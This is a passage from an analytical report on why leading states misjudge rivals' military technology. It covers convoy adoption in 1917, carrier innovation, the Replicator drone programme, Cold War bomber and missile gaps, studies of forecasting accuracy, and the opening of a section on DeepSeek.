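The agency could also avoid the problem by marking which warnings rest on weak evidence. The loose standard adds 31 such warnings, of which four (13 per cent) are right. With those 31 marked, a minister could reserve expensive responses for the other 14. This works only if analysts can judge the strength of their own evidence, which the CIA's nuclear analysts failed to do with Soviet uranium.

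Real leaders also tire of false alarms. Betts pointed out that a more sensitive warning system can make the people it is meant to alert less responsive. The CIA's scientific office had thought a Soviet satellite possible in late 1956, then in early 1957, and both dates passed without a launch. The estimates only covered what the Soviets could do, so they were not strictly false alarms, but a busy reader might well have remembered them that way.

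Betts was equally sceptical about the usual remedies. Planning for the worst case is expensive and can provoke the rival. Appointing someone to argue against the prevailing view may bring out a neglected possibility, but leaders have little time to listen and soon discount a person whose job is to disagree.

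## Why do leading armed forces adopt some new technologies late?

Armed forces can be slow to change even when their government believes a warning. Companies have the same problem. An engineer at Kodak, the American maker of photographic film, built the first digital camera in 1975, and the company's executives accurately estimated how long digital photography would take to catch on. They ignored the technology because they thought of Kodak as a chemical company. Wirtz (2023), in *A Strategist's Guide to Disruptive Innovation*, concludes that organisations that have mastered their surroundings often lack the will and ability to respond when those surroundings change.

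Better forecasts would not have helped Kodak. The main theories attribute late adoption to how an organisation spends its money and whose careers depend on the old methods, rather than to status-quo bias, though Kodak's executives may have had that bias.

### Why good managers neglect inferior products

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, set out the most influential of these theories in 1997. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, he argued that good managers succeed by listening to their customers and investing in what the business does well, but that this can lead them to ignore a disruptive rival. Christensen contrasted disruptive innovations with sustaining ones, which improve a product in ways existing customers already value.

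His best-known example is American steel. Berman (2016), in *The Disruptors*, an article published by the Israeli military, retells it:

1. In the 1960s, small companies called minimills began melting scrap in electric furnaces. They were 20 per cent more efficient than the big steelmakers, but their steel was good enough only for rebar, the rods that reinforce concrete.
2. Rebar made up 4 per cent of steel output and earned a margin of only 7 per cent. The big companies could earn more from better steel, so they let the minimills have the rebar market.
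3. The price of rebar then collapsed, and the minimills had to find something more profitable. They learned to make angle iron, where margins were 12 per cent.
4. The same thing happened there, and over several decades the minimills worked their way up the market and drove out the established firms.

At each step, the big companies gave up their least profitable product and invested where they earned more. A manager who proposed competing for rebar would have been asking the company to accept a lower return on a product that no important customer wanted.

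An armed force has missions, budgets and senior officers who value particular weapons, but no customers in this sense. Terry Pierce's *Warfighting and Disruptive Technologies* applies Christensen's terms to armed forces and finds that most military innovations are sustaining. For example, continuous-aim gunfire made naval guns far more effective without changing what the ships were for.

The analogy with business is weakest on feedback. A steelmaker can see from its accounts that it is losing a market, while a navy at peace may not learn that it has fallen behind until a war starts. Neglecting a new weapon is therefore more dangerous for a navy, but also easier to defend, because nobody can yet show that the weapon works. Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015) complained in *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* that the theory had been widely misunderstood and loosely applied, so it is worth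 checking how much of it fits a military case.

### The Royal Navy and the submarine

The political scientist Gautam Mukunda has used Christensen's theory to explain why the Royal Navy struggled against German submarines in the First World War, as has Berman. Britain had easily won the battleship race. In 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made every earlier battleship obsolete, and it began the war with 22 ships of the new type to Germany's 15.

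Britain had the most submarines, 75 to Germany's 30, according to 1914-1918-online's *Atlantic U-boat Campaign* (2016), but it used them mainly to patrol its coasts and screen the battle fleet. Submarines were poorly suited to attacking trade under international law, which required a warship to stop a merchant vessel, search it and see to the safety of its crew before sinking it. A submarine had no room for prisoners and was in danger whenever it surfaced. Germany ignored the law, and from 1 February 1917 its U-boats sank merchant ships around Britain without warning. German naval leaders calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of British shipping a month for six months would force Britain to surrender.

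The best defence was the convoy, a group of merchant ships sailing together under the protection of warships. Navies had given up convoys when steam replaced sail, but Britain had escorted troopships this way since 1914 and ships trading with the Netherlands since July 1916. On the Dutch route it had lost only one ship, a straggler, before the German campaign began. Even so, when the War Cabinet proposed convoys in March 1917, the Admiralty, which ran the navy, refused to extend them to ocean trade.

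Admiralty officers thought a convoy would be a bigger target, that merchant captains could not keep formation, and that the ports could not handle so many ships at once. Some dismissed convoys as merely defensive. The officers also believed they had too few escorts, partly because they had overcounted the ships that needed protection. The Admiralty used customs figures that recorded every arrival and departure, about 2,400 a week. When Commander R. G. H. Henderson and Norman Leslie of the Ministry of Shipping checked, they found that only about 140 ships a week were making ocean voyages. The Admiralty had also assumed that each merchant ship would need its own escort.

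The Admiralty approved ocean convoys on 27 April, at the end of the worst month of the war for shipping. The losses below are German figures for all Allied and neutral ships sunk by U-boats.

| Month in 1917 | Tons sunk | Progress of ocean convoys |
|---|---|---|
| February | 520,412 | None |
| March | 564,497 | None |
| April | 860,334 | Approved on 27 April |
| May | 616,316 | First trial convoys |
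| June | 696,725 | Regular convoys from Virginia and Canada |
| July | 555,514 | Regular convoys from Gibraltar and the South Atlantic |
| August | 472,372 | First convoys leaving Britain |

Losses fell slowly because most ships sailed alone for much of this period. Ships in convoy were lost at about a tenth of the rate of ships outside it. Of the 16,539 ships that sailed across the Atlantic in convoy by the end of the war, 154 sank, less than 1 per cent, including stragglers and ships lost to the hazards of the sea. The Allies' growing supply of depth charges, mines and patrol aircraft also helped reduce losses.

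The Germans also misjudged their new weapon. From February to July they sank an average of about 636,000 tons of shipping a month, not all of it British, but Britain did not surrender.

Christensen's theory fits Germany's use of submarines better than Britain's response to them. Germany did find a use for submarines that made British battleships largely irrelevant. But Berman goes too far in saying that the British understood their strategic importance only once they were losing merchant ships. Martin (2011), in *The Complexity of Strategy*, describes a year-long prewar argument about submarines among Admiral Fisher, the politician Arthur Balfour, the historian Julian Corbett and others. They reached a consensus only by falling back on established ideas. The navy was not hostile to new machines, either. Defence-in-Depth (2016), a military history blog, shows that it had proposed, tested and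 begun using aircraft against submarines between 1912 and 1914.

The shortage of escorts was also partly real. In March 1917 planners calculated that convoys would need 75 destroyers, but had 43. The United States entered the war on 6 April and sent some 30 more. A navy with no attachment to battleships might still have hesitated in March, although it would probably have checked its shipping figures sooner. The British navy adapted within months and kept control of the sea. Submarines did not replace its fleet the way minimills replaced the big steelmakers.

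### Cost and organisational change

Christensen's theory explains why a leader might neglect a new technology, but not which technologies it will neglect. The political scientist Michael Horowitz tries to answer this with what he calls adoption-capacity theory, which he summarises in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). A force that wants to adopt a major innovation has to clear two hurdles:

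- *Cost.* This depends on the price of each unit and on whether the technology is commercial or purely military. Commercial technology is usually easier for other countries to copy.
- *Organisational change.* This is high if the innovation changes what the force sees as its main task, or threatens the status of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

Together, the two hurdles suggest who should gain from an innovation.

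| | Little organisational change | Much organisational change |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | It spreads quickly and nobody keeps an advantage for long | Flexible forces gain, including poor ones, and established forces lag |
| **High cost** | Rich states gain | It spreads slowly, and the few that manage it keep their advantage |

Leading armed forces can usually afford a new technology. They are more likely to fail to reorganise around it, because it is hard to argue for painful changes in a force that believes it is already the best.

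Horowitz's main example is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918. As the world's best operator of battleships, it first saw carriers as a source of aircraft to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies turned the carrier into a mobile airfield that could attack on its own, which transformed naval warfare. Britain could afford carriers and knew how to build them, so Horowitz is right to look for the cause in the organisation.

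The American case is harder for the theory to explain. Battleship admirals dominated the US Navy too. Zweibelson's paper on how military institutions resist new ideas quotes Admiral William Benson, the head of the navy in 1919, who could not "conceive of any use that the fleet will ever have for aircraft". Benson secretly tried to abolish the navy's aviation division. In 1920 the navy bombed an old ship with dummy bombs filled with sand, in a test allegedly designed to make aircraft look ineffective. Yet the navy kept experimenting with carriers and was ready to use them in 1941. Wirtz describes how, after the Battle of Midway in June 1942, it limited its battleship programme to four ships already under construction and cancelled the next class.

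A powerful elite with a lot to lose does not always prevent change. To predict which navy would succeed, Horowitz needs a way to measure flexibility in advance. Otherwise "inflexible" is only a label for the navies that turned out to be late. Britain's carriers also suffered because the Royal Air Force, which had other priorities, controlled much of naval aviation for most of the years between the wars, a problem that had little to do with battleship admirals.

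Horowitz compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which people can build into almost anything, rather than to a weapon like the aircraft carrier. If military AI stays close to commercial AI, it should spread quickly and give the first country to use it only a brief advantage. If it needs specialised military research or enormous computing power, rich states should gain more. He warns that the United States could repeat Britain's experience with the carrier by inventing the technology and then letting others make better use of it.

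Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, puts even less weight on being first. He argues that technologies like electricity change the ranking of great powers mainly by spreading through the whole economy, which takes decades and depends on how many engineers and ordinary companies can use them. A country could therefore lead in inventing AI and still gain less than one that uses it more widely.

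Ding's argument is about long-term economic power, so it does not contradict Horowitz, and a government that may have to fight a war in the next few years can take little reassurance from it. Even when a technology is widely used in the economy, that does not guarantee that the armed forces will use it. American companies now develop autonomous systems far faster than the US Navy develops its traditional ships and aircraft, but the navy has had trouble taking advantage of that speed.

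### When changing early does harm

Kendrick Kuo's dissertation (2022) argues against concluding from all this that armed forces should simply change faster. Kuo considers innovation an unreliable measure of military power because what a force gives up to innovate may matter as much as what it gains.

Kuo compares how the British and German armies innovated with tanks between the wars. The Germans developed a way for tanks, infantry and artillery to fight together, while the British formed armoured brigades that consisted almost entirely of tanks and expected them to fight with virtually no support. In North Africa in 1941 and 1942, the British brigades performed badly and had to relearn older methods.

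Kuo blames the combination of growing commitments and shrinking resources, which tempts a force to gamble on a new method that promises to do more with less. The force funds the new method by cutting older capabilities before it knows whether the method works, so if the method fails, the force has lost the older capabilities too.

One campaign cannot show how often early adoption goes wrong, and Kuo presents the comparison only as a test of whether his theory is plausible. But he has found a weakness in earlier research, because most scholars of military innovation studied changes that had improved performance, so their work could not show that either. Stephen Rosen, whose book shaped the field, looked for bad innovations in the US military and reported finding no clear cases.

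Kuo's argument also helps distinguish prudent delay from the Admiralty's. By March 1917 the Admiralty had eight months of good results from convoys on the Dutch route, and trying them elsewhere did not require scrapping any battleships. The British army had no comparable wartime evidence for brigades made up almost entirely of tanks.

### Replicator

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous drones and other uncrewed vehicles within two years. They were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose in large numbers. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) quotes Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, who wanted to overcome China's "advantage in mass: more ships, more missiles, more forces". An enemy might also have to shoot down each drone with a much more expensive missile.

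By the deadline in August 2025, the Pentagon had fielded hundreds of drones, according to several current and former officials (DefenseScoop, 2025), but its goal was to field thousands. The exact number is classified (The Washington Times, 2025). T. S. Allen, who had directed the programme until a few months earlier, defended its record, saying that the goal had been on track when he left and that his team had put thousands more drones on contract (Maher, 2025). Drones on contract did not count towards the goal until they were fielded. Two years was still fast by the Pentagon's usual standards. Wirtz estimates that the US Navy takes between ten and thirty years to make a fundamental innovation.

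Some of the trouble was with the drones themselves. Responsible Statecraft, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some were unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to make in large numbers. Some were unfinished or existed only as a concept when the Pentagon chose them. The Pentagon also struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones at once, which was essential to the plan.

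Procurement was another problem. In October 2023 the defence analyst Bill Greenwalt told Congress that the Pentagon's buying system could meet Replicator's timetable only in very limited circumstances and outside the normal budget rules. Some potential suppliers called the Pentagon's approach "very disorganized and confusing". Members of Congress complained that they could not find out what they were paying for, because the Pentagon kept most details secret for security reasons.

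Replicator's cost was modest by Pentagon standards. The Pentagon asked to move $300 million from other programmes in 2023, received $200 million for 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025. Some observers still worried that Replicator would take money from munitions and long-range anti-ship missiles, the kind of sacrifice Kuo warns about. Officials replied that the drones would supplement expensive weapons, not replace them.

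Horowitz's theory correctly predicts that a leading force would struggle more with organisation than with the price of a drone. But neither he nor Christensen explains why the control software did not work. Part of the delay came from immature technology, and a more flexible Pentagon might only have bought more drones that were not ready.

### The US Navy's autonomous ships

The evidence that organisation causes delay is stronger for the US Navy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, interviewed more than 200 officials about the navy's robotic ships, submarines and aircraft. In *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), a summary of a classified audit completed in March 2025, GAO reports that the navy had researched such systems for several decades but had turned few into regular programmes.

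GAO found that robotic systems had to compete for money with traditional ships, submarines and aircraft carriers. Many of these were priority programmes, so little money was left for robotic systems. This is close to Christensen's account of the steel companies, in which money goes to the products that already matter most. Separate parts of the navy also handled surface vessels, submarines and aircraft, so nobody had a full view of how much they all needed the same sensors and software.

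The navy also fixed detailed requirements too early, before it began building its two largest projects, a big uncrewed surface ship and a very large uncrewed submarine. Leading companies instead build a version, test it with users and revise their plans. GAO had already found that the navy's method leads to long delays and to equipment that is less useful by the time it arrives.

Senior officers had recognised most of this for over a decade. In 2021 the navy published a plan to reorganise around capabilities instead of individual types of ship, but it had not carried out the plan by March 2025. GAO partly blames frequent changes of leadership. An officer who starts a reorganisation may have moved on before it produces anything, while a shipbuilding programme continues whoever is in charge. The navy agreed with GAO's recommendations, and later in 2025 it put one executive in charge of buying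 all its robotic systems, which GAO says may solve some of the problems.

### Ukraine, China and the difference between drones and AI

Ukraine shows that armed forces can adopt new technology much faster when they have to. According to the Congressional Research Service, observers estimated that Ukraine was using as many as 10,000 cheap drones and similar systems a month. At that rate, it would use several hundred in a day or two, about as many as the US Replicator program delivered in two years.

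Ukraine's speed in adopting drones does not prove that its army is naturally more flexible than the American one. Many Ukrainian drones fly short distances over a land front, while American forces in the Pacific would need drones that can fly long distances and cope with bad weather. The Congressional Research Service questions whether the systems chosen for the Pentagon's Replicator program can do this. Ukraine also learns every day in combat which drones work, and for this reason Kuo treats wartime adaptation separately from peacetime innovation.

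China's progress is much harder to judge. The Chinese armed forces publish nothing comparable to GAO's audits, so foreigners can read about American delays in detail but learn little about Chinese ones. This could easily make China look more efficient than it is. Hicks's remark about Chinese mass does not settle the question, because she was talking about ships, missiles and troops, and a force can have more of these without adopting drones or AI faster.

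Counting drones is also a poor way to measure the use of AI. Horowitz points out that a remote-controlled robot need not contain any AI. Drones in a swarm coordinate with one another without human direction, which the Congressional Research Service thinks would probably require further advances in AI or communications. Other military uses of AI do not involve steering a vehicle. Project Maven, which the Pentagon had begun by 2018, aimed to use image recognition to analyse drone video. An army could use AI widely in planning, supply and intelligence without buying new vehicles, and outsiders would find this much harder to see than a fleet of drones.

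A lack of adequate tests may delay the most sensitive military uses of AI. According to an analysis republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), the Pentagon has done little to identify and reduce the errors that AI systems make in the field. It was also not on course to develop tools that could predict the effects of combat decisions made by AI, including whether they would comply with the law of war. Without such tools, on this account, commanders could not responsibly authorise some uses, such as a network that links sensors directly to weapons. If this is right, waiting is prudent, but a force that fails to develop the tests while it waits is choosing to prolong the delay.

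The Pentagon is still pursuing cheap drones. In late 2025 it moved Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group within Special Operations Command. The Royal Australian Air Force's *‘It’s alive’* says the group focuses on larger attack drones, while a separate programme, Drone Dominance, covers smaller ones. PureSource News, a minor news site, reports that the White House requested $54.6 billion for the group in fiscal year 2027, up from about $226 million the year before. All but about $1 billion of that would depend on a separate budget bill. If Congress provides the money, a lack of funds will no longer explain any delay, but the risk Kuo describes will be much greater, because the Pentagon could commit tens of billions of dollars before it has software that can control the drones.

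## Do states overrate rivals' technology as often as they underrate it?

Before Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered six large cruisers to match a Japanese design that did not exist. In most of the other errors described so far, a leading state underrated a rival. But governments and their scientists have also feared foreign technology that never appeared, or appeared in much smaller numbers than expected.

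| Case | What Americans feared or expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | Germany might build one first (1942) | Germany decided against a crash programme in June 1942 |
| Soviet heavy bombers | 400 to 600 by 1960, including tankers (1957 estimate) | The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 (1960 estimate) | Four launchers |
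| Japanese supercomputers | Japan might take the lead in critical technologies (late 1980s) | American firms dominated most markets outside Japan by 1993 |
| Iraqi chemical and biological weapons | Iraq had them (2002 estimate) | Inspectors found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion |

### Weapons a rival could have built

Albert Einstein, Leo Szilard and other scientists pressed the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared Germany was building one. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, Hitler's armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The American project went ahead and took 0.4 per cent of US economic output in 1944.

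Even a small chance that Hitler would have the world's only atomic weapons could justify a very expensive precaution, so fearing a German bomb did not mean predicting one. The Bulletin's article accepts that the scientists were right to press ahead in 1942, given how little they knew about the German programme.

The bomber gap began with a 1955 air display. The Soviets probably had only ten Bison jets, but their pilots apparently flew them past the reviewing stand repeatedly in different formations, so observers thought they had seen at least 20. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* explains that analysts then allowed for aircraft under repair and concluded that there might be 40.

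Analysts inferred that Moscow had started a crash programme, so they raised their forecasts. In 1954 they had expected about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959, which turned out to be nearly right. In *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, the president's son compared the 1957 estimate of 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers in 1960 with the next year's estimate of only 100 to 200. Seeing real aircraft had made the forecasts worse for about three years, because the analysts assumed that the Soviet Union wanted a bomber force like the American one. In 1956 they had acknowledged that Moscow might concentrate on missiles instead, which it did.

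The missile forecasts were even further off. According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), analysts thought in December 1957, two months after Sputnik, that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960 they forecast 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. In September 1961, with much better coverage of the likely sites, they put the number at only 10 to 25.

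Even that was too high. A later estimate published by the State Department put deployment of the first Soviet ICBM at four launchers at a single complex. The declassified 1961 estimate, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), gives 10 to 25, although the Bulletin's article, following Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, attributes the figure of four to it.

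The analysts knew their evidence was poor. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, wrote in early 1961 that they would have preferred to give no numbers, but that the missile was too dangerous to leave out. So they asked American experts how many missiles a country could build in a given time after a successful test. They also reasoned that the Soviets might have deployed missiles even though there was no firm evidence of it. Soviet leaders had probably decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and to develop a better one. The analysts could not have known this in December 1957, before the decision was made, but by 1960 they had had two years to notice its results.

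American analysts did not exaggerate every Soviet missile programme. The September 1961 estimate confirmed an earlier figure of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. It also concluded that Moscow wanted more of these than they had supposed.

### Japan's "critical technologies" and Iraq's missing weapons

In the late 1980s Americans worried that Japan would overtake them in technology, and government bodies, academics and industry groups published dozens of lists of "critical technologies". Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, examine whether these lists picked the right things. They propose that a technology deserves the attention of a country's leaders only if it meets three conditions:

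- It is important to the economy or the armed forces.
- Companies and military services, left to themselves, would invest too little in it or ignore its risks.
- The resulting gains or losses fall on one country rather than being shared with its rivals.

Ding and Dafoe multiply the three factors, so a technology that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Machine guns, for example, are essential to an army, but almost any country can make or buy them.

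By this standard the United States made errors in both directions. Its false positives were technologies it wrongly treated as strategic. In 1986, for example, it negotiated limits on imports of machine tools from Japan and other countries, although many of the tools were standard models that several countries could supply. The limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that would have made the United States less dependent on Japan. Officials should have concentrated on the few types that Japan dominated, such as grinders for ceramics.

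Its false negatives were strategic technologies that it overlooked. When the clothing company Avtex announced in 1988 that it was closing, the armed forces discovered that it was the only source of a rayon fibre they needed for missiles and rockets. The Pentagon's weapons also used about 400 programming languages and variants, but the office responsible for introducing a common language never had a budget of more than $7 million.

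These errors differ somewhat from overrating and underrating Japan, because a government could know exactly how good Japanese machine tools were and still be wrong about whether they mattered. Ding and Dafoe also identify the errors by applying their own theory, so the errors cannot independently confirm it. Their evidence on trade statistics is more relevant to the question. For 1985 to 1988, American officials counted a deficit of $17 billion in high-tech industries, a category that included cash registers and weighing scales. Counting only high-tech products gave a surplus of $3.5 billion.

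The fears about computing are harder to judge because Washington acted on them, protecting its supercomputer makers because it expected strong competition. By 1993 American companies had 85 per cent of the European public-sector market for supercomputers, but this does not prove that the threat was imaginary, since the protection may have helped them succeed.

There is no such doubt about Iraq. According to *Individuals vs. BARD*, politicians of both American parties later condemned the reports used to justify the invasion for their inadequate analysis. As with the Soviet missiles, analysts did not treat a lack of evidence as a reason for doubt. But the error was about whether Iraq still had old kinds of weapons, so it is weak evidence of how well the United States judges new technology.

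### Why famous cases cannot settle the question

Underestimates of a rival's technology tend to be easier to notice than overestimates. An unexpected success usually becomes public through an event such as a bomb test or a satellite launch. Journalists and legislators ask who failed to predict it, and historians later read the files. When a feared weapon doesn't appear, no event prompts an inquiry. The forecast was probably secret, and analysts lower it a little each year until nobody remembers the original.

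This can make an unbiased forecaster look badly biased. Suppose an agency judges 100 foreign programmes and overrates as many as it underrates.

| | Rival did better than forecast | Forecast was about right | Rival did worse than forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programmes | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Chance that a case becomes famous | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Famous cases | 10 | 0 | 2 |

A historian who collected the famous cases would find ten underestimates and two overestimates, and no successes at all. More generally,

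famous underestimates ÷ famous overestimates = (all underestimates ÷ all overestimates) × (chance that an underestimate becomes famous ÷ chance that an overestimate does)

If underestimates were five times as likely as overestimates to become famous, and a historian found equal numbers of famous cases of each, then overestimates would have been five times as common. Nobody knows how likely each kind of error is to become famous, so we cannot use the ratio of famous cases to work out how often states make each one.

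The best-known overestimates are also a biased sample, because people remember the ones that led to a war or an arms programme, and writers choose examples that suit their argument. The Bulletin's article, for example, warns against panic, including over Chinese AI, and all its historical cases are exaggerated threats.

During the Cold War, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter claimed that US intelligence consistently underestimated Soviet strength. An essay in The New York Review of Books replied that intelligence had usually overestimated it, and pointed out that the Soviet threat had rarely turned out greater than the estimated "worst case". That is weak evidence of overestimation, because even an unbiased forecaster's worst case should rarely be exceeded. A better test is whether the truth fell above the middle estimate about as often as below it. The essay made a stronger point when it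 accused pessimists in Washington of treating the worst case as the likely one.

### Records that include the successes

A fairer test starts with a list of forecasts that were not chosen for being wrong. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, Abbot Smith, who worked on the estimates, explains why the CIA had no such list. He guessed that the estimates produced since 1950 contained at least 25,000 judgements. Many were impossible to check because they concerned a foreign leader's private troubles or the results of an American policy that Washington never tried. Most of the rest were so easy that he compared scoring them to calculating a professional baseball team's batting average against amateurs.

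Smith instead listed the Soviet weapons he thought most important to forecast. The table adds the hydrogen bomb, which he discusses separately, and leaves out two weapons for which he gives either no forecast date or no outcome.

| Soviet weapon | Forecast | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet medium bomber | In service in 1952 (made in 1950) | 1954 | Overrated |
| Hydrogen bomb | Test possible by mid-1955 (March 1953) | Tested in August 1953 | Underrated |
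| Anti-aircraft missile | Soviet design possible by 1955 (October 1953) | German-based type in service in 1953, the next type in 1958 or 1959 | Mixed |
| ICBM | Ready for series production about 1963, or 1960 at the earliest (October 1954) | In service in 1960 | Underrated |
| Missile defence | In service between 1963 and 1966 (1959) | 1968 | Overrated |
| New missile submarine | 6 to 12 missiles (1965) | 16 missile tubes | Underrated |

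Three forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was mixed, but six cases are far too few to establish a tendency. Smith concluded that no important Soviet weapon had appeared without warning, but he was defending his own office, and he counted a weapon as predicted even if the forecast date was off by several years.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, did the kind of audit that Smith thought impossible. They used reports that 15 Canadian government analysts had written about the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. The internal versions gave a numerical probability for most forecasts, such as 1 in 10 that a country would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two experts from outside the unit determined what had happened. Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts that were vague or had unclear outcomes,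 and scored the remaining 1,514.

The analysts did very well. In 94 per cent of cases they were on the right side of 50 per cent. Mandel and Barnes also calculated the Brier score, which is the average of

(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The Canadians scored 0.074. Putting in the forecasts without clear outcomes raised this only to 0.090, and putting in those without numbers raised it to 0.097.

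Mandel and Barnes's results also partly answer Smith's complaint about easy questions. They had experts rate each forecast as easier or harder. When an event that happened was compared with one that did not, the analysts had given the event that happened a higher probability about 97 per cent of the time among the easier forecasts and 91 per cent among the harder ones. But this rating is crude, and a question about whether a government will survive six months may be simple compared with one about a secret laboratory.

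The main error was underconfidence, with probabilities too close to 50 per cent. The correction that best fitted the data would change a forecast of 75 per cent to about 92 per cent, and one of 25 per cent to about 8 per cent. Forecasts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers.

An underconfident analyst can either overrate or underrate a rival. Giving a 25 per cent chance to a foreign project that really has an 8 per cent chance overrates it, while giving 75 per cent to a project that really has a 92 per cent chance underrates it. The Canadians' average probability was within one percentage point of the share of events that happened, so they did not generally expect too much or too little to happen. But the events were of many kinds, and Mandel and Barnes did not classify them by whether they were good or bad for a rival.

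Mandel and Barnes's results also don't carry over easily to technology. The forecasts they studied looked only about a year ahead, while the CIA had to predict missile forces three or four years ahead. Political forecasters often do well by expecting things to stay the same, but that doesn't help predict the date of a first test. Mandel and Barnes also point out that intelligence organisations seldom keep such records, so a unit that wrote down its probabilities for years may have been unusually careful.

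A larger study provides evidence that forecasting skill is real, but it too is about politics. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Tetlock, 2015) reports on a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events. Some people forecast better than others, and they tended to keep doing so over the two years.

Long-range technology forecasts have a much worse record. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined 40 technologies that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* had named as coming breakthroughs. Only four had reached $10 billion in sales 10 to 15 years later. That sales threshold is demanding, and magazine editors have reason to choose exciting technologies. Still, the errors were mostly overestimates, so forecasters can expect too much of a new technology even when they don't fear a rival.

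### What decides the direction of the error

An agency that cannot see a rival's finished weapons has to estimate them from inputs such as factories, materials and skilled workers. CIA analysts thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium, and most expected its first bomb years later than it came. A decade later, analysts assumed the Soviet Union would build missiles about as fast as American experts thought possible, so they predicted far more than it built. Analysts tend to estimate too low when they rely on a supposed shortage, because a determined government can find new supplies or another method, and too high when they rely on what a country could produce, because its government may not want to produce that much.

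The fears of a German atomic bomb, a bomber gap and a missile gap were errors of this second kind. Each time, the feared programme was at least conceivable, but the rival government chose to spend its money on something else. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* says that virtually all the effort in collecting and analysing intelligence went into Soviet capabilities, while analysts often simply assumed what Moscow intended.

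States are less likely to overrate or underrate a rival's technology when they have direct evidence of what the rival has achieved. In June 1961 the CIA (1961) explained that its estimates of Soviet bombers now rested mainly on good information about production and military units, while its missile estimates relied much more on indirect evidence. The bomber estimates had been close to reality since 1958, but in September 1961 the CIA had to cut its missile estimates sharply.

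Secrecy makes errors larger, whether states are overrating a rival or underrating it. When Japan closed its factories to outsiders in the 1930s, American observers assumed that it was still copying foreign aircraft. They assumed after Sputnik that the Soviet Union, which hid its missile sites, was building missiles as fast as it could. In both cases they lacked evidence and relied on what they already believed. Low regard for a rival therefore leads to underestimates only where evidence is thin or where people discount the evidence they have. Low regard can also fade within a decade. The United States doubted Soviet engineers in 1948, but by the end of 1957 it was crediting them with 500 missiles.

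Military services also have reasons to prefer overestimates or underestimates. The US Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, repeatedly gave the highest figures. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* records the Air Force as expecting Soviet ICBMs towards the top of the 140 to 200 range for mid-1961. After the September revision, the Air Force still claimed there had been about 50 launchers that summer. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, often argued for lower numbers. But budgets do not explain most of the error. Every agency on the intelligence board, including the CIA, which did not buy missiles, accepted a range whose lowest figure was 35 times the true number.

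Analysts underrated the first Soviet ICBM and then overrated it. In 1954 they expected it in about 1963. After Sputnik they expected it between mid-1958 and mid-1959, but it entered service in 1960. In the later 1960s they underrated the Soviets again, expecting too few ICBMs, a criticism that Smith accepted as just. In the 1970s, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), the United States seriously overestimated what the Soviet ICBM force could do.

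Mandel and Tetlock (2018) hypothesize in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that analysts whose managers warn them about only one bias may shift towards the opposite one, which could explain such swings. The missile record has another possible explanation. Moscow built few ICBMs at first and then a great many, so analysts who were slow to notice each change would have erred in both directions even without worrying about blame.

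On this evidence, the general claim that established powers underrate their rivals is unproven. No study has measured the direction of error in a large set of technology forecasts chosen without regard to how they turned out, and the short list of Soviet weapons has nearly equal numbers of overestimates and underestimates. There is better support for a narrower claim about when a weapon will first appear. A leading state is likely to expect it too late if it believes the rival lacks some essential material or skill, or if the rival uses a method the leader has abandoned, as happened with the Soviet atomic bomb and the Japanese torpedo. There are exceptions, such as the Soviet jet medium bomber, which arrived two years after American analysts expected it. Once a weapon has appeared, the leader may instead overestimate how many the rival will build. The United States greatly overestimated the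 numbers of Soviet Bison bombers and early ICBMs.

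## How well has the United States judged Chinese AI?

American estimates of Soviet bombers became accurate once analysts had good information about real aircraft. Analysts can study Chinese AI more directly by running the models themselves, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best ones. Even so, the best-known American misjudgement of Chinese AI was about a company that some American computer scientists had been following for years.

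### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou and belongs to a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer. It released a general model, V3, in December 2024, followed in January 2025 by R1, which reasons through a problem step by step before answering. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, R1 rivalled o1, the reasoning model of the American company OpenAI, at a thirtieth of the cost. On 27 January American technology shares fell sharply, especially those of the chipmaker Nvidia, but partly recovered later that week.

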